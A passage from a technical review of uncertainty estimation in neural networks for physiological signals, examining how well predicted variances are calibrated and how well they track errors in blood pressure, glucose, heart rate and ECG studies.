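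If the total variance is about 240 mmHg² and the variance output's share rounds to 100%, the disagreement contributes at most 1.2 mmHg², a spread of about 1 mmHg. That is too little to explain the improvement in the larger network's ENCE from 0.109 to 0.058, so the improvement must have come mainly from the variance output itself, which dropout can change by regularising the network during training. For new patients, nearly all the predicted uncertainty came from the output that the GNLL trains.

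One would expect uncertainty about the model to be larger for new patients, not smaller. QUMPHY describes the high aleatoric share as reasonable because the task may be ill-posed, meaning that one pulse wave can correspond to several pressures. That explanation seems right but incomplete, because a dropout network can also be consistently wrong about an unfamiliar patient. QUMPHY describes the larger network's higher epistemic share on seen patients as surprising, and suggests that the method may not separate the two kinds of uncertainty well.

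The good calibration on unseen patients is not guaranteed either. QUMPHY trained another GNLL network on a related selection of the surgical recordings. On that selection's test set, the network's predicted standard deviation for systolic pressure averaged 9.8 mmHg, while its MAE was 18.3 mmHg. Gaussian errors with that MAE would have a standard deviation of about 23 mmHg.

### Individual errors and predicted spreads

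Bench and colleagues nevertheless describe every method's small-scale reliability as poor, and worst on unseen patients. They base this on plots of prediction error against predicted spread, with a line marking where the two are equal. They write that predictions from a model with good small-scale reliability should lie around this line, but in their plots the errors at any given spread varied widely.

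Perfect Gaussian spreads would produce the same wide scatter around the line where error equals predicted spread. Suppose the correct spread for a group of readings is 15 mmHg. Errors close to zero will be the most common, and about 38% of errors will be smaller than 7.5 mmHg. About 5% will be larger than 30 mmHg. Only 10% will be between 13.5 and 16.5 mmHg, within 10% of that spread.

If a plot of absolute error against predicted standard deviation showed nearly every reading close to the line where the two are equal, that would be a bad sign for a Gaussian model. When the network predicted a standard deviation of 15 mmHg, it would be wrong by about 15 mmHg almost every time and hardly ever by 3. An interval extending slightly more than one standard deviation either side of the estimate would contain nearly all the readings instead of about 70%.

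The same problem affects an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Uncertainty quantification with approximate variational learning for wearable photoplethysmography prediction tasks*. Bench, Desai and colleagues (2025) conclude from similar plots that their networks probably overpredict uncertainty for individual readings. But even when a predicted Gaussian standard deviation is correct, about 68% of errors are smaller than it and half are smaller than about two-thirds of it, so most points will seem to have too much uncertainty.

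Such plots can still be useful if readers compare them with the pattern expected of Gaussian errors. At each level of predicted standard deviation, about half of the absolute errors should be below 0.67 standard deviations, 68% below one and 95% below two. The best versions did well on the ENCE, which tests a related property.

The CRPS gives another rough check. For Gaussian errors with correct spreads, the average CRPS is 0.71 times the mean absolute error, however much the spreads vary. On unseen patients, the ratio was between 0.70 and 0.71 for all six versions in the table. This is consistent with the good coverage, although a constant spread would give the same ratio if the errors as a whole were Gaussian.

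### Repeated readings from one patient

A better reason to doubt that the spreads are reliable for individuals is that each bin mixes readings from many patients, and the network may make a similar error on every reading from the same patient.

The difference between seen and unseen patients suggests how large that shared error could be. If the errors are Gaussian, the larger network's ensemble has a root mean square error of 10.8 mmHg on seen patients and 15.4 mmHg on unseen ones. The squares are 117 and 238, and their difference of 121 corresponds to a standard deviation of 11 mmHg. Having earlier data from a patient apparently removes about half of the squared error. This estimate is rough because the two test sets contain different patients and the seen-subject networks may still have some of this error.

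Suppose an error with this standard deviation differs between patients but stays the same across each patient's readings. A predicted spread of 15.4 mmHg would be correct for the population, but the root mean square error would be 10.8 mmHg for a patient with no shared error and 24.5 mmHg for a patient whose readings are all shifted by 22 mmHg. The ENCE could still be zero even if every reading had the same predicted spread.

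This matters when someone averages ten readings. If the errors were independent, the spread of the average would be 15.4/√10, or 4.9 mmHg. With a shared error of 11 mmHg, it would be √(121 + 117/10), or 11.5 mmHg. A device that treated the readings as independent would report less than half the actual spread of the average, even though its spread for each reading was right.

The unseen-subject test set has an average of 400 recordings per patient, which is enough to calculate the mean error and the mean of z² separately for each patient. The spread of mean errors across patients would show how much of the predicted variance comes from uncertainty about the person rather than the recording.

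### Adding noise to the signal

Experiments with artificial noise show that calibration has little to do with accuracy. QUMPHY's researchers added random noise to the PPG signals and measured the MAE and ENCE of two networks, XResNet1d50 and the smaller PP-Net. They set the noise level as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. At 30 decibels the noise has a thousandth of the signal's variance, at 20 decibels a hundredth, and at 0 decibels the same variance.

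On seen patients, the MAE rose steadily as the noise increased. Noise had a small effect even at a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 decibels, which QUMPHY takes as a sign that the networks rely on very fine details of each patient's pulse wave. On unseen patients, noise made no difference until the ratio fell below 20 decibels, which suggests that those details don't help with new patients.

On seen patients, the estimates got worse under heavy noise while the calibration error clearly fell. When noise hides the pulse wave, a network can at best learn the average pressure and how much pressures vary. In these data, it would estimate about 115 mmHg with a spread of 19 mmHg for every recording. Like the constant spread in the opening example, that prediction is calibrated but contains no information about the patient.

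ENCE can therefore improve even as the blood pressure estimate becomes useless, so a low ENCE is reassuring only if the estimate's error is also well below that of always guessing the same value.

On unseen patients, noise did not improve calibration, and the ENCE stayed in the same range at every noise level. QUMPHY calls this interesting but doesn't explain it. The number of test patients may be part of the reason. If most of the variation in pressure is between patients, chance alone will typically make the standard deviation of pressure among 144 people differ from the population value by nearly 5%. A network that had learned the population's mean and spread perfectly would then have an ENCE of nearly 0.05, about the same as the best versions had with clean signals, so there would be little miscalibration for noise to remove.

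There was more room for improvement on seen patients, where the single networks began with an ENCE above 0.10. All 1,293 test patients had also supplied training data, so the average and spread learned in training would fit the test set closely.

QUMPHY also filtered out low or high frequencies before training. Strong filtering reduced accuracy, but the calibration error was not clearly related to the cutoff. Removing everything above 4 Hz did not significantly change the MAE for either group of patients.

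### Training on fewer recordings

In another experiment, QUMPHY trained the networks on random fractions of the training and validation recordings and tested them on the full test set. On seen patients, the MAE kept falling roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of recordings. On unseen patients, it stopped falling at about 6% of the data, or 25,000 recordings.

QUMPHY attributes this plateau to errors in blood pressure measurement. It combines a standard deviation of 8 mmHg for a patient monitor with one of 11.7 mmHg for the difference between finger and reference measurements of systolic pressure. The combined standard deviation is 14.2 mmHg, which corresponds to an MAE of about 11.3 mmHg, not far below the networks' 12.5 mmHg. The same calculation for diastolic pressure gives 8.9 mmHg.

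The argument has two weaknesses. First, the networks reached a diastolic MAE of 7.8 mmHg on unseen patients, which is below the supposed limit. Second, random measurement error would limit accuracy for both seen and unseen patients, yet the best systolic MAE on seen patients was 8.38 mmHg, with reference pressures from the same database. A lasting difference between each patient's finger and arterial pressure could explain the gap between the two groups, since a network could learn it for seen patients. In that case, the limit would come from differences between people rather than noise in the readings.

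The plateau may have a simpler explanation. The researchers reduced the data by drawing recordings at random, so the 6% subset still had an average of about 22 recordings for each of the 1,158 training patients. More recordings of the same people didn't help, but the experiment didn't test whether ten times as many people would, which matters more for a device meant for new patients.

With small training sets, the ENCE was higher and varied more on unseen patients, but was slightly lower on seen patients. More data therefore did not always improve calibration, even when it improved accuracy. The result on unseen patients would fit variance collapse, although QUMPHY doesn't report whether the spreads were too narrow or too wide.

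### The choice of dropout rate

The variational-learning study by Bench and colleagues tested only seen patients, but it shows how much a dropout model depends on a setting that the developer chooses. The researchers trained a 19-layer network with the GNLL at dropout rates of 1%, 5% and 40%, and kept the weights with the lowest validation loss. (The study also tested a newer method of approximate Bayesian training, but not on blood pressure, because of its computing cost and the difficulty of choosing its settings.)

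The systolic MAE was 9.51 mmHg at 1% dropout, 8.59 at 5% and 11.20 at 40%. The reliability diagrams looked better at the lower rates. Raising the dropout rate also increased the share of the variance that counted as epistemic. A developer can therefore change how much "model uncertainty" a device reports without changing the patients or the amount of training data.

Across recordings, the aleatoric and epistemic parts of the predicted uncertainty correlated at between 0.72 and 0.81 for both systolic and diastolic pressure. Some correlation is natural, because very noisy signals may also be rare in the training data. But with a correlation this high, adding the epistemic part will mostly widen spreads that were already wide, and will do little to change how the recordings rank by uncertainty.

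The study also reports the share of estimates in each accuracy grade of an IEEE standard for wearable blood pressure devices. At 5% dropout, 42.6% of systolic estimates were in the best grade (errors up to 5 mmHg) and 45.1% were in the worst (errors above 7 mmHg). If all the errors came from a single Gaussian with the same MAE, only about 36% would be within 5 mmHg. The excess of small errors would be expected if some recordings were much easier than others, a difference that predicted variance should reflect. But heavy-tailed noise of the same size in every recording could produce the same excess.

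### Evidence on ranking

None of these blood pressure evaluations reports a correlation between predicted spread and error, or a risk–coverage curve. The variational-learning study correlates the two parts of the uncertainty with each other, not with the errors. It also describes work by Han and colleagues, who estimated blood pressure from camera-recorded pulse signals and found that uncertainty rose with error, but it cautions that their test was small.

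The best versions probably rank groups of readings correctly by error, though the evidence is indirect. In QUMPHY's plots for unseen patients, the systolic spreads range from roughly 10 to 35 mmHg. If the spreads differ substantially between bins and the average gap between spread and error is only 4%, the root mean square error must generally rise with the spread. How useful this ranking is depends on how many readings have spreads well away from the average, which the ENCE doesn't measure.

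Suppose the predicted spreads are correct and follow a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 15 mmHg and a standard deviation of 3.75 mmHg. Their correlation with absolute error would be only 0.31, because that measure has a ceiling. Even so, discarding the half of the readings with the largest spreads would reduce the root mean square error from 15.5 to 12.2 mmHg. If the standard deviation of the spreads were 1.5 mmHg, the same rule would reduce the error only from 15.1 to 13.8 mmHg. The existing predictions would be enough to plot how the real error changes as readings are discarded. Bench and colleagues list thresholds for keeping or rejecting an estimate as future work.

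## How well does it track error for glucose, heart rate and the electrocardiogram?

Some glucose and heart rate studies directly measure how well uncertainty ranks errors, which the blood pressure evaluations do not. The best rank correlations are between 0.6 and 0.7, but they came from models that did not use the GNLL. Researchers who trained with the GNLL mostly plotted the predicted variance for a few hours of data or showed that it rises with physical activity. The exception is a very large electrocardiogram study, in which a plain GNLL network had a worse likelihood than it would have had with a constant variance.

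### Comparing uncertainty methods for glucose

*Uncertainty quantification in neural network-based glucose prediction for diabetes* (Tan and McBeth, 2026) provides the most direct comparison for glucose. It used sensor readings from 25 people with type 1 diabetes, taken every five minutes for at least two weeks. The models took three hours of glucose, insulin doses, carbohydrate intake and one further signal, such as heart rate, as input and forecast glucose at each step up to 30 minutes or an hour ahead. The first 60% of each patient's data was used for training, the next 20% for validation and the last 20% for testing. This is a seen-subject split, because the test patients also appear in the training data.

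Tan and McBeth compared three ways of producing uncertainty. Their dropout networks trained on squared error, and their uncertainty is the scatter of repeated predictions. Bayesian ridge regression is a linear model that assumes one noise level and adds a term for uncertainty about its weights. The third method, *deep evidential regression*, is the closest to the GNLL. The network outputs a mean and three other numbers, α, β and ν, which describe a range of plausible Gaussians. Averaging over those Gaussians gives a Student's t distribution, and training minimises its negative log-likelihood, plus a small penalty that discourages confidence where errors are large. The predicted variance is

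σ² = (1 + 1/ν) · β/(α − 1)

The table gives the range of results across all network types and input signals. The coverage gap is the average difference between intended and observed coverage.

| Method | Rank correlation with error | Coverage gap, 30 minutes | Coverage gap, 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential networks | 0.63 to 0.68 | 1.5 to 5 points | 0.4 to 2 points |
| Bayesian ridge | 0.47 to 0.52 | 12 points | 10 points |
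| Dropout networks | 0.12 to 0.31 | 7 to 15 points | 14 to 23 points |

The dropout intervals were too narrow. This is expected from networks with no variance output, because most of the error in a glucose forecast comes from meals and activity that no version of the model can predict. The comparison therefore shows the value of learning a noise level, but not whether the evidential loss is better than the GNLL, because Tan and McBeth did not test a GNLL network.

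Evidential regression is also meant to separate the two kinds of uncertainty, with β/(α − 1) as the aleatoric part and the rest as epistemic. But the likelihood depends on β and ν only through β(1 + ν)/ν, so it doesn't determine that split. With α = 4, for example, the pairs β = 300, ν = 2 and β = 225, ν = 1 have the same likelihood and the same total variance of 150, but the epistemic part is 50 for the first pair and 75 for the second. Only the added penalty distinguishes the two pairs. Tan and McBeth avoid the problem by using the total variance for their intervals and correlations. They criticise an earlier evidential glucose model, by Zhu and colleagues, for building its intervals from the epistemic part alone.

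### How much of the correlation comes from lead time?

A correlation of 0.68 is high for single errors. If the spreads are correct and the errors Gaussian, the spreads must differ several-fold between forecasts to produce it. Differences between patients and moments may explain some of that variation, but lead time is a simpler explanation. A forecast 30 minutes ahead has a much larger error than one five minutes ahead, and any reasonable model gives it a larger spread. If the correlation pools all the steps of each forecast, lead time alone will make it positive.

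The ridge result suggests that this effect is large. Ridge regression assumes the same noise for every patient and every moment, yet its correlation was about 0.48 at 30 minutes and 0.52 at an hour. If errors were Gaussian, with a spread that grew in proportion to lead time and depended on nothing else, the expected rank correlation would be 0.52 over the six steps of a 30-minute forecast and somewhat higher over twelve steps. Uncertainty about the weights could also have contributed, since it grows for unusual inputs and even slight growth can affect a rank correlation.

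The right baseline for the evidential networks is therefore a correlation of about 0.5, not zero. They still exceeded it, so their spreads probably contain some information about the patient's current state. Calculating the correlation separately for each lead time would show how much.

### An early network trained with the GNLL

Martinsson, Schliep and colleagues (2019), in *Blood Glucose Prediction with Variance Estimation Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained a recurrent network with the plain GNLL. They used eight weeks of readings from each of six people with type 1 diabetes, all of whom appear in both training and testing. The network takes only the last hour of glucose values and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for the level 30 or 60 minutes later.

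The model's root mean square error, averaged over patients and 100 random starts, was 18.9 mg/dL at 30 minutes and 31.4 at an hour, compared with 22.4 and 36.4 for repeating the last known value. Martinsson and colleagues did not measure how well the predicted standard deviations matched these errors. They plotted the standard deviations over eight hours for two patients, the ones whose glucose was easiest and hardest to forecast.

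Patients' typical errors ranged from 16.0 to 21.7 mg/dL at 30 minutes. These differences between patients are too small to make the predicted spread useful on their own, so a useful spread has to change from hour to hour within one patient. If the network had learned only each patient's typical error, and the errors were Gaussian, the correlation between spread and absolute error would be about 0.12.

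Martinsson and colleagues tested what the network could learn about such changes by training it on an artificial signal that switches between −1 and 1 every 20 steps. When they added random noise to each value, the network predicted a wider spread. In another version, they varied the time between switches, with a standard deviation of three steps. The predicted spread then widened when a switch was due, because the network could not predict its exact timing. When both values are equally likely, the GNLL is lowest for a mean of 0 and a spread of 1.

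These experiments confirm that a network trained with GNLL can learn to anticipate both uncertain changes and noisy readings. The switches were easy to anticipate, though, because they came at nearly regular intervals, unlike meals.

### Does the spread widen before glucose rises or falls?

A network can predict a larger variance before a rapid change only if its inputs contain some sign that the change is coming. When someone eats without recording it, the glucose readings from the hour before may look like those from any other hour of stable glucose. The best variance for that history is an average over all such hours in the training data, including the many that no meal followed. Once glucose starts to climb, the network can predict a larger variance for the next half hour. Recorded meals and insulin doses may allow it to do so earlier.

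In Tan and McBeth's plot of one patient's hour-ahead glucose forecasts, the evidential Transformer's interval of two spreads was visibly wider where glucose changed direction. They mark three periods in which the forecast itself missed hypoglycaemia (glucose below 70 mg/dL) but the interval could have triggered a warning. They say that other models in the study did not always show this widening.

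Their scores for detecting hypoglycaemia cover the whole test set. For hour-ahead forecasts with heart rate as an input, an ordinary Transformer detected 63% of low readings and the evidential version detected 89%. But Bayesian ridge, whose intervals were too wide overall, detected 88%. Wider spreads make warnings more frequent across all forecasts. If the forecast is 90 mg/dL, a spread of 12 gives a 5% chance of a level below 70, while a spread of 24 gives a 20% chance. A system that warns when this chance reaches 10% would catch more low readings with the larger spread, but it would also raise more false alarms.

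The area under the precision–recall curve takes false alarms into account by averaging the share of warnings that are correct over all levels of sensitivity. For forecasts an hour ahead, the evidential Transformer scored 0.85, compared with 0.74 for ridge and 0.73 for the dropout Transformer. This is better evidence that its probabilities are useful, although part of the difference comes from its more accurate mean forecasts. Their average relative error was 8.1%, against 10.1% for ridge.

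None of these scores shows directly whether the spread is the right size just before glucose falls. A researcher could check this by grouping forecasts by how fast glucose was already changing when the network made them, then calculating the mean of z² in each group. A mean well above 1 during rapid falls would mean the spread had not widened enough. Grouping by whether hypoglycaemia followed would be misleading, because even a perfect model fails a test that selects cases by their outcome.

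### What a glucose benchmark measures

The data and splits of these two studies differ too much for a direct comparison. In *GlucoBench*, Sergazinov, Chun and colleagues (2024) tried to standardise evaluation with five public datasets of 5 to 201 people each after cleaning. They held out 10% of people entirely. For everyone else, they reserved 16 hours of later readings to test the models on people seen in training. Each model forecast the next hour, and they trained the neural networks 20 times, with ten random starts on each of two splits.

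They score uncertainty by test likelihood and by calibration over the whole test set. Levi and colleagues satisfied this looser kind of calibration with random spreads, so a good calibration score does not mean that the spreads follow the errors. The two strongest models are Gluformer, which predicts a mixture of distributions, and the Temporal Fusion Transformer, which predicts quantiles, so neither is a plain GNLL network.

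Gluformer's calibration error was higher on new patients in four of the five datasets. It roughly doubled in a dataset of five people and rose by 84% in a dataset of seven, but rose by only 9% and 6% in datasets of 56 and 192. With only five or seven people, the held-out group may be a single person.

Gluformer's likelihood, however, improved on new patients in four of the five datasets. In the seven-person dataset, the likelihood rose from −2.15 to −1.17 while the calibration error also rose, from 0.06 to 0.12. The likelihood also depends on how predictable the new patients are. Sergazinov and colleagues found much smaller errors for healthy people than for people with diabetes, and smaller errors at night than by day. A new patient with steady glucose can therefore improve the likelihood even if the model misjudges the size of its errors for that patient.

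The same differences suggest a better baseline than a constant spread: a table of average errors by diagnosis and time of day. Such a table would already rank forecasts by expected error to some extent, and a learned variance should rank them better.

### Heart rate variance that rises with activity

Heart rate from a wrist sensor should be a good test of predicted variance, because arm movements can add false peaks to the signal at a rate close to the pulse. In *DeepPulse*, Ray, Collins and Ponnapalli (2022) trained a network with a likelihood loss on eight-second windows of PPG and accelerometer readings. The network outputs a mean and a standard deviation, and ten passes with Monte Carlo dropout give an epistemic variance. They used four datasets with 10 to 24 recording sessions each and tested on one held-out session at a time. The mean absolute error ranged from 2.12 to 5.05 beats per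 minute.

Ray and colleagues plotted the aleatoric variance against activity and true heart rate, and it rose with both. The epistemic variance was higher for activities with fewer recordings. In one dataset the two kinds of uncertainty had little or no correlation, unlike in blood pressure estimation, where their correlations were above 0.7. But the study did not compare either variance with the network's errors. Ray and colleagues list validation as future work and suggest adding noise to the signals.

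A rise in average spread alongside average error is weak evidence that the spread tracks the error of individual readings. Suppose the average spread is 3 beats per minute at rest and 8 during running, and the average errors follow the same pattern. Among the running windows, the spreads could still have no relation to the errors. A runner's watch could not then use the spread to choose which readings to withhold, and an activity label from the accelerometer would be just as useful. DeepPulse's error figures are also in some doubt, because a comparison table in a later heart rate paper by Bieri and colleagues marks them as a mixture of training and testing errors.

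### Camera recordings with added noise

Ma and Chen (2025), in *RF-BayesPhysNet*, added noise and measured its effect on the ranking. Their network estimates heart rate from small changes in facial skin colour on video. They trained it on recordings of 30 people and tested it on 12 others, with about two minutes of video per person.

The uncertainty comes from random draws of the network's weights, not from the GNLL. Some layers have a distribution over each weight instead of a fixed value. For each test recording, the program draws 20 sets of weights and uses the variance of the 20 resulting heart rates as the uncertainty. The training loss rewards a predicted pulse wave that correlates with the true one, includes a signal-to-noise term and keeps the weight distributions close to a chosen starting distribution. It doesn't compare the variance with heart rate errors.

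| Noise level | Rank correlation with error | Coverage of 95% interval | Average interval width (beats per minute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 | 87% | 4.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.63 | 86% | 4.8 |
| 0.05 | −0.01 | 41% | 33.3 |
| 0.1 | −0.19 | 31% | 25.7 |

Between noise levels of 0.01 and 0.05, the average interval became seven times wider, but within the noisier recordings the uncertainty no longer ranked the errors at all, and more than half of the true heart rates lay outside the intervals. Someone who plotted only uncertainty against noise would have counted the widening as a success. At the highest noise level, the intervals became narrower again, and the most uncertain estimates tended to have smaller errors.

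The intervals at 0.05 extend about 17 beats per minute either side of the estimate. If the errors are Gaussian and the interval width is constant, 41% coverage implies an error standard deviation of about 31 beats per minute. The same calculation at 0.1 gives 32. Possibly the estimates were already close to useless at 0.05, so the errors had little room to grow, and the network's wrong answers only became more consistent.

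The result for clean video is good but less certain than its P-value of 0.00 suggests. At the 0.05 noise level, the correlation of −0.0082 has a P-value of 0.65, which corresponds to about 3,000 readings. The twelve two-minute videos total 24 minutes, so there were roughly two readings per second. These readings overlap heavily, but the P-values treat them as independent. A few people with poor recordings could produce much of the clean-video correlation.

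The intervals are narrow even without noise. A width of 4.6 beats per minute corresponds to a spread of about 1.2, while the root mean square error was 6.6. A few very large errors probably account for most of that gap, since the mean absolute error was only 2.56.

### Discarding uncertain heart rates

In *BeliefPPG*, Bieri, Streli and colleagues (2023) measured how much a device would gain by withholding its most uncertain heart-rate estimates. Their network divides the range from 30 to 210 beats per minute into 64 bins and assigns each a probability. The bins can represent two candidate heart rates at once, such as the pulse and the rhythm of a swinging arm. The network is trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, so its results are not evidence about the GNLL.

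Because heart rate changes gradually, a second step combines the network's probabilities for the current window with those from earlier windows, weighting each possible change by how often changes of that size occurred in the training data. A sudden jump to the rhythm of the arm's movement therefore gets less weight.

Bieri and colleagues tested the method on unseen subjects in eight public datasets, leaving out one session at a time, a fifth of the sessions, or a whole dataset. With one session left out, the mean absolute error was 3.57 beats per minute on PPG-DaLiA, the largest dataset and the only one recorded during everyday life.

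They ranked the estimates by entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many bins. Over all datasets and experiments, discarding the most uncertain 1% of estimates reduced the mean absolute error by 4%, and discarding 5% reduced it by 15%. Since the remaining 95% had 0.85 times the original error, the discarded 5% had an average error of (1 − 0.95 × 0.85)/0.05, or 3.9 times the original. The same calculation gives 5 times for the most uncertain 1%.

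Ranking readings by the standard deviation of the predicted distribution gave almost the same results as ranking them by entropy. This suggests that a model that outputs only a variance may be good enough for deciding which readings to discard, though a GNLL network would still have to learn the right variance. The predicted probabilities were well calibrated overall but slightly overconfident at high confidence levels.

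The pooled result does not show how much of the gain came from particular datasets or activities. Errors in PPG-DaLiA were highest while people climbed stairs. If most of the discarded windows came from exercise, the watch would lose the readings that runners want most.

Ray's (2024) thesis, *Wearable Multi-wavelength Photoplethysmography Deep Learning Heart Rate Estimation*, introduced recordings from 20 people with a wide range of skin types, made with blue, green, red and infrared light. In a pilot analysis, the mean absolute error was 8.4 beats per minute for people with high melanin and 6.1 for those with low melanin. After processing that accounted for uncertainty, the error was 3.3 for both groups.

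Rejecting uncertain samples also made the estimates more reliable, but left fewer of them. If the device rejected many more readings from people with darker skin, it would serve them less well even if the remaining readings were equally accurate across groups. A study of selective rejection should therefore report the share of readings kept for each group as well as the error.

### Electrocardiograms and rare values

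The electrocardiogram evidence here comes from one far larger study, *HypUC* (Upadhyay, Bade and colleagues, 2023), which used ECGs from a Mayo Clinic collection of 8.9 million recordings from more than 2.5 million patients. *HypUC* estimated age, time to death, blood potassium level and ejection fraction, which is the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. For potassium, it used 2.1 million ECGs for training, 0.4 million for validation and 1.7 million for testing. These counts are of ECGs, and patients in the collection have three or four each on average, so the counts don't show whether any test patients were also in the training set.

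Most potassium levels are normal, but the dangerous ones are rare. A network can achieve a low average error by estimating a normal level for nearly everyone. Upadhyay and colleagues counter this by giving rare target values more weight. Their loss is

λ₁ · |y − μ| / d(y)^λ₂ + λ₃ · ((y − μ)²/σ² + log σ²)

Here d(y) is the density of training targets near y, estimated by smoothing their distribution. For time to death they set λ₂ to 0.5, so a value ten times rarer than another gets about three times the weight. For ejection fraction they set λ₂ to 0.1, so the rarer value gets only 1.3 times the weight.

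The second part of the loss is twice the GNLL, but its coefficient, λ₃, is only 0.0001, while the coefficient of the absolute-error term, λ₁, is 1. When targets are rescaled to a standard deviation of one and errors are typical, the absolute-error term affects the predicted mean thousands of times more strongly than the GNLL term does. The variance therefore has almost no influence on the mean, much as in the faithful loss. The model can still learn the variance at a normal pace because the training algorithm, Adam, adjusts the step size for each network weight separately.

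After training, Upadhyay and colleagues use the validation set to adjust the predicted spreads. They first multiply every spread by the same factor, the square root of the mean z². Then they divide the range of estimates into narrow bins and, for each bin, find the smallest extra factor that brings a chosen share of errors within the adjusted spread.

If the chosen share is 68%, and 68% of the errors for estimates near 6 mmol/L lie within 1.5 adjusted spreads, every spread in that bin is multiplied by 1.5. Using a separate factor for each bin allows for larger errors at abnormal potassium levels, which a single factor can't do. But the rarest estimates have few validation cases, so their factors are the least certain. With a share of 95%, the result would be the half-width of an interval, about twice the standard deviation.

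### Did the ECG variance beat a constant spread?

Upadhyay and colleagues found that HypUC was more accurate on all four tasks than a network trained on the GNLL alone. Its mean absolute error was 0.32 mmol/L instead of 0.38 for potassium, and 6.7 years instead of 8.2 for age. HypUC's uncertainty calibration error, which measures the gap between squared error and predicted variance, was 4 to 13 times lower. HypUC changed both the loss and the calibration, so this comparison doesn't separate their effects.

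The published mean squared errors also allow a comparison with a constant-variance baseline. If a model kept the same estimates but used its root mean square error as the standard deviation for every prediction, its full Gaussian negative log-likelihood would be ½ log(2πe × mean squared error). The table compares this value with the published scores, where lower is better.

| Target | GNLL network | Constant spread, same estimates | HypUC | Constant spread, same estimates |
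|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to death | 5.89 | 3.64 | 3.45 | 3.42 |
| Age | 7.84 | 3.88 | 3.70 | 3.58 |
| Potassium | 8.76 | 0.68 | 3.12 | 0.61 |
| Ejection fraction | 9.83 | 3.97 | 4.28 | 3.87 |

The GNLL network's spreads did much worse than a constant spread on all four targets. HypUC's spreads came close to the constant spread for time to death and age but did not beat it. The result for HypUC depends on how the researchers calculated the score. If they used the form in their training loss, which doubles the GNLL and omits its constant term, HypUC would beat the constant spread on every target except potassium, while the GNLL network would still do worse on all four.

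The study's coverage figures are harder to use because they don't fit the printed interval formula. Upadhyay and colleagues report that nominal 95% intervals contained 91% to 94% of the true values for HypUC and 88% to 89% for the GNLL network, with similar results for versions trained on the logarithm of the target. But the formula extends only 0.82 predicted standard deviations either side of the estimate, which would contain 59% of Gaussian errors if the predicted standard deviations were right. The average interval length for age is 11.3 years, or 5.65 either side, which could hardly contain 92% of the true ages when the average error is 6.7 years. The figures make more sense if the intervals actually extended 1.645 standard deviations each way, which is the usual 90% interval, and the published length is the half-width.

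HypUC's larger spreads did seem to go with larger errors. Upadhyay and colleagues chose an entropy threshold on the validation set and flagged test ECGs whose predicted distributions exceeded it. A Gaussian's entropy depends only on σ, so this flags the ECGs with the largest spreads. As they lowered the threshold, the mean absolute error of the unflagged ECGs fell on every task.

Some of this ranking may come from the estimated value itself, because the calibration factor depends on it. Discarding predictions with large spreads may therefore mainly remove patients whose estimates fall in a difficult range. For potassium, that range could include the dangerous levels the system is meant to find. Sending those patients for a blood test would be sensible, but the lower average error would then be measured mostly on healthy people.

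### Results by study

The table lists the main result of each study with a stated training loss.

| Study and signal | Loss | Patient split | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and McBeth, glucose | Student's t likelihood with a penalty | Seen, later data | Rank correlation with error | 0.63 to 0.68, against about 0.5 for ridge regression |
| Martinsson and colleagues, glucose | GNLL | Seen, later data | Example plots and artificial signals | Spread widened with noise and uncertain timing; no score against patients' errors |
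| Sergazinov and colleagues, glucose | Mixture likelihood (Gluformer) | Both | Calibration over the whole test set | Worse on unseen patients in four of five datasets |
| Ray and colleagues, wrist PPG | Gaussian likelihood with dropout | One session left out | Variance against activity and heart rate | Rose with both; no comparison with errors |
| Ma and Chen, face video | Pulse-wave correlation, with random weights | Unseen | Rank correlation with error | 0.66 on clean video, −0.19 with the most noise |
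| Bieri and colleagues, wrist PPG | Cross-entropy over 64 bins | Unseen | Error after discarding 5% of estimates | 15% lower |
| Upadhyay and colleagues, ECG | GNLL | Counted in ECGs | Likelihood against a constant spread | Worse on all four targets |
| Upadhyay and colleagues, ECG | Weighted absolute error plus GNLL, then calibration | Counted in ECGs | Error after discarding high-entropy ECGs | Lower on all four targets |

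## Which features of physiological data break the Gaussian model?

A network can predict its mean squared error correctly and still give misleading intervals. The reference measurements may contain errors, the network's errors may not follow a Gaussian distribution, or all the readings from one patient may be wrong in the same direction. Dangerous values are also rare in most datasets, so the predicted spread is least certain for the values where treatment decisions depend on it.

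### Noise in the reference measurement

The GNLL compares each estimate with a reference reading, which is never exactly the true pressure. If the reference has random errors that are independent of the network's, the best variance is the sum of two parts:

σ²(x) = mean squared error against the true pressure + variance of the reference error

Suppose the network's estimates differ from the true pressure with a standard deviation of 12 mmHg, and the cuff readings used for training differ from it with a standard deviation of 8 mmHg. The network learns to predict a standard deviation of √(144 + 64), or 14.4 mmHg. An interval of one predicted standard deviation either side of the estimate then contains the true pressure 77% of the time instead of 68%. A test against the same type of cuff can't reveal the excess, because the test errors contain the same noise. The opposite problem arises when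 a researcher trains a network on precise references and tests it with this cuff. The predicted standard deviation of 12 mmHg is correct for the true pressure, but the cuff's noise raises the mean of z² to 1.44.

QUMPHY attributes the plateau in accuracy on new patients to this kind of noise. Its lower limit of 11.3 mmHg for the systolic MAE combines deviations of 8 mmHg for the patient monitor and 11.7 mmHg for finger measurements, but neither deviation fits this dataset well.

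The 8 mmHg figure comes from the manual for the Solar 8000M monitor. GE Healthcare's *Service Manual Solar 8000M/i Patient Monitor* (2008), a later manual for the same series, gives that figure for the inflatable cuff. But the reference pressures in the surgical database were measured inside an artery. For pressure measured that way, the 2008 manual gives an accuracy of 2% or 1 mmHg, whichever is greater, not counting the pressure transducer. At 115 mmHg, 2% is 2.3 mmHg.

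The 8 mmHg in the manual may be a limit the cuff meets rather than a measurement of its noise. *Continuous Non-invasive finger cuff CareTaker® comparable to invasive intra-arterial pressure* (Gratz, Deal and colleagues, 2017) cites a standard that accepts a monitor if its average error is at most 5 mmHg and the standard deviation of its errors is at most 8 mmHg, and the manual lists the same two numbers.

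The 11.7 mmHg is the standard deviation of the difference between finger devices and a reference. It already includes the reference's error, so adding the monitor's 8 mmHg error counts that noise twice. Without the 8 mmHg, the expected MAE falls to 9.3 mmHg. The expected MAE also depends heavily on the finger device. *A prototype photoplethysmography-based cuffless device shows promising results in tracking changes* cites comparisons of the Nexfin device with arterial pressure in which the standard deviation was 6.5 mmHg, which would give an MAE of 5.2 mmHg.

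A finger device's error may not limit the network. These devices measure pressure with an inflatable finger cuff, while a PPG clip measures only light. QUMPHY argues that a fingertip signal presumably contains information about finger pressure. But the network trains on arterial pressure, so it can learn any consistent relationship between the pulse wave and that pressure.

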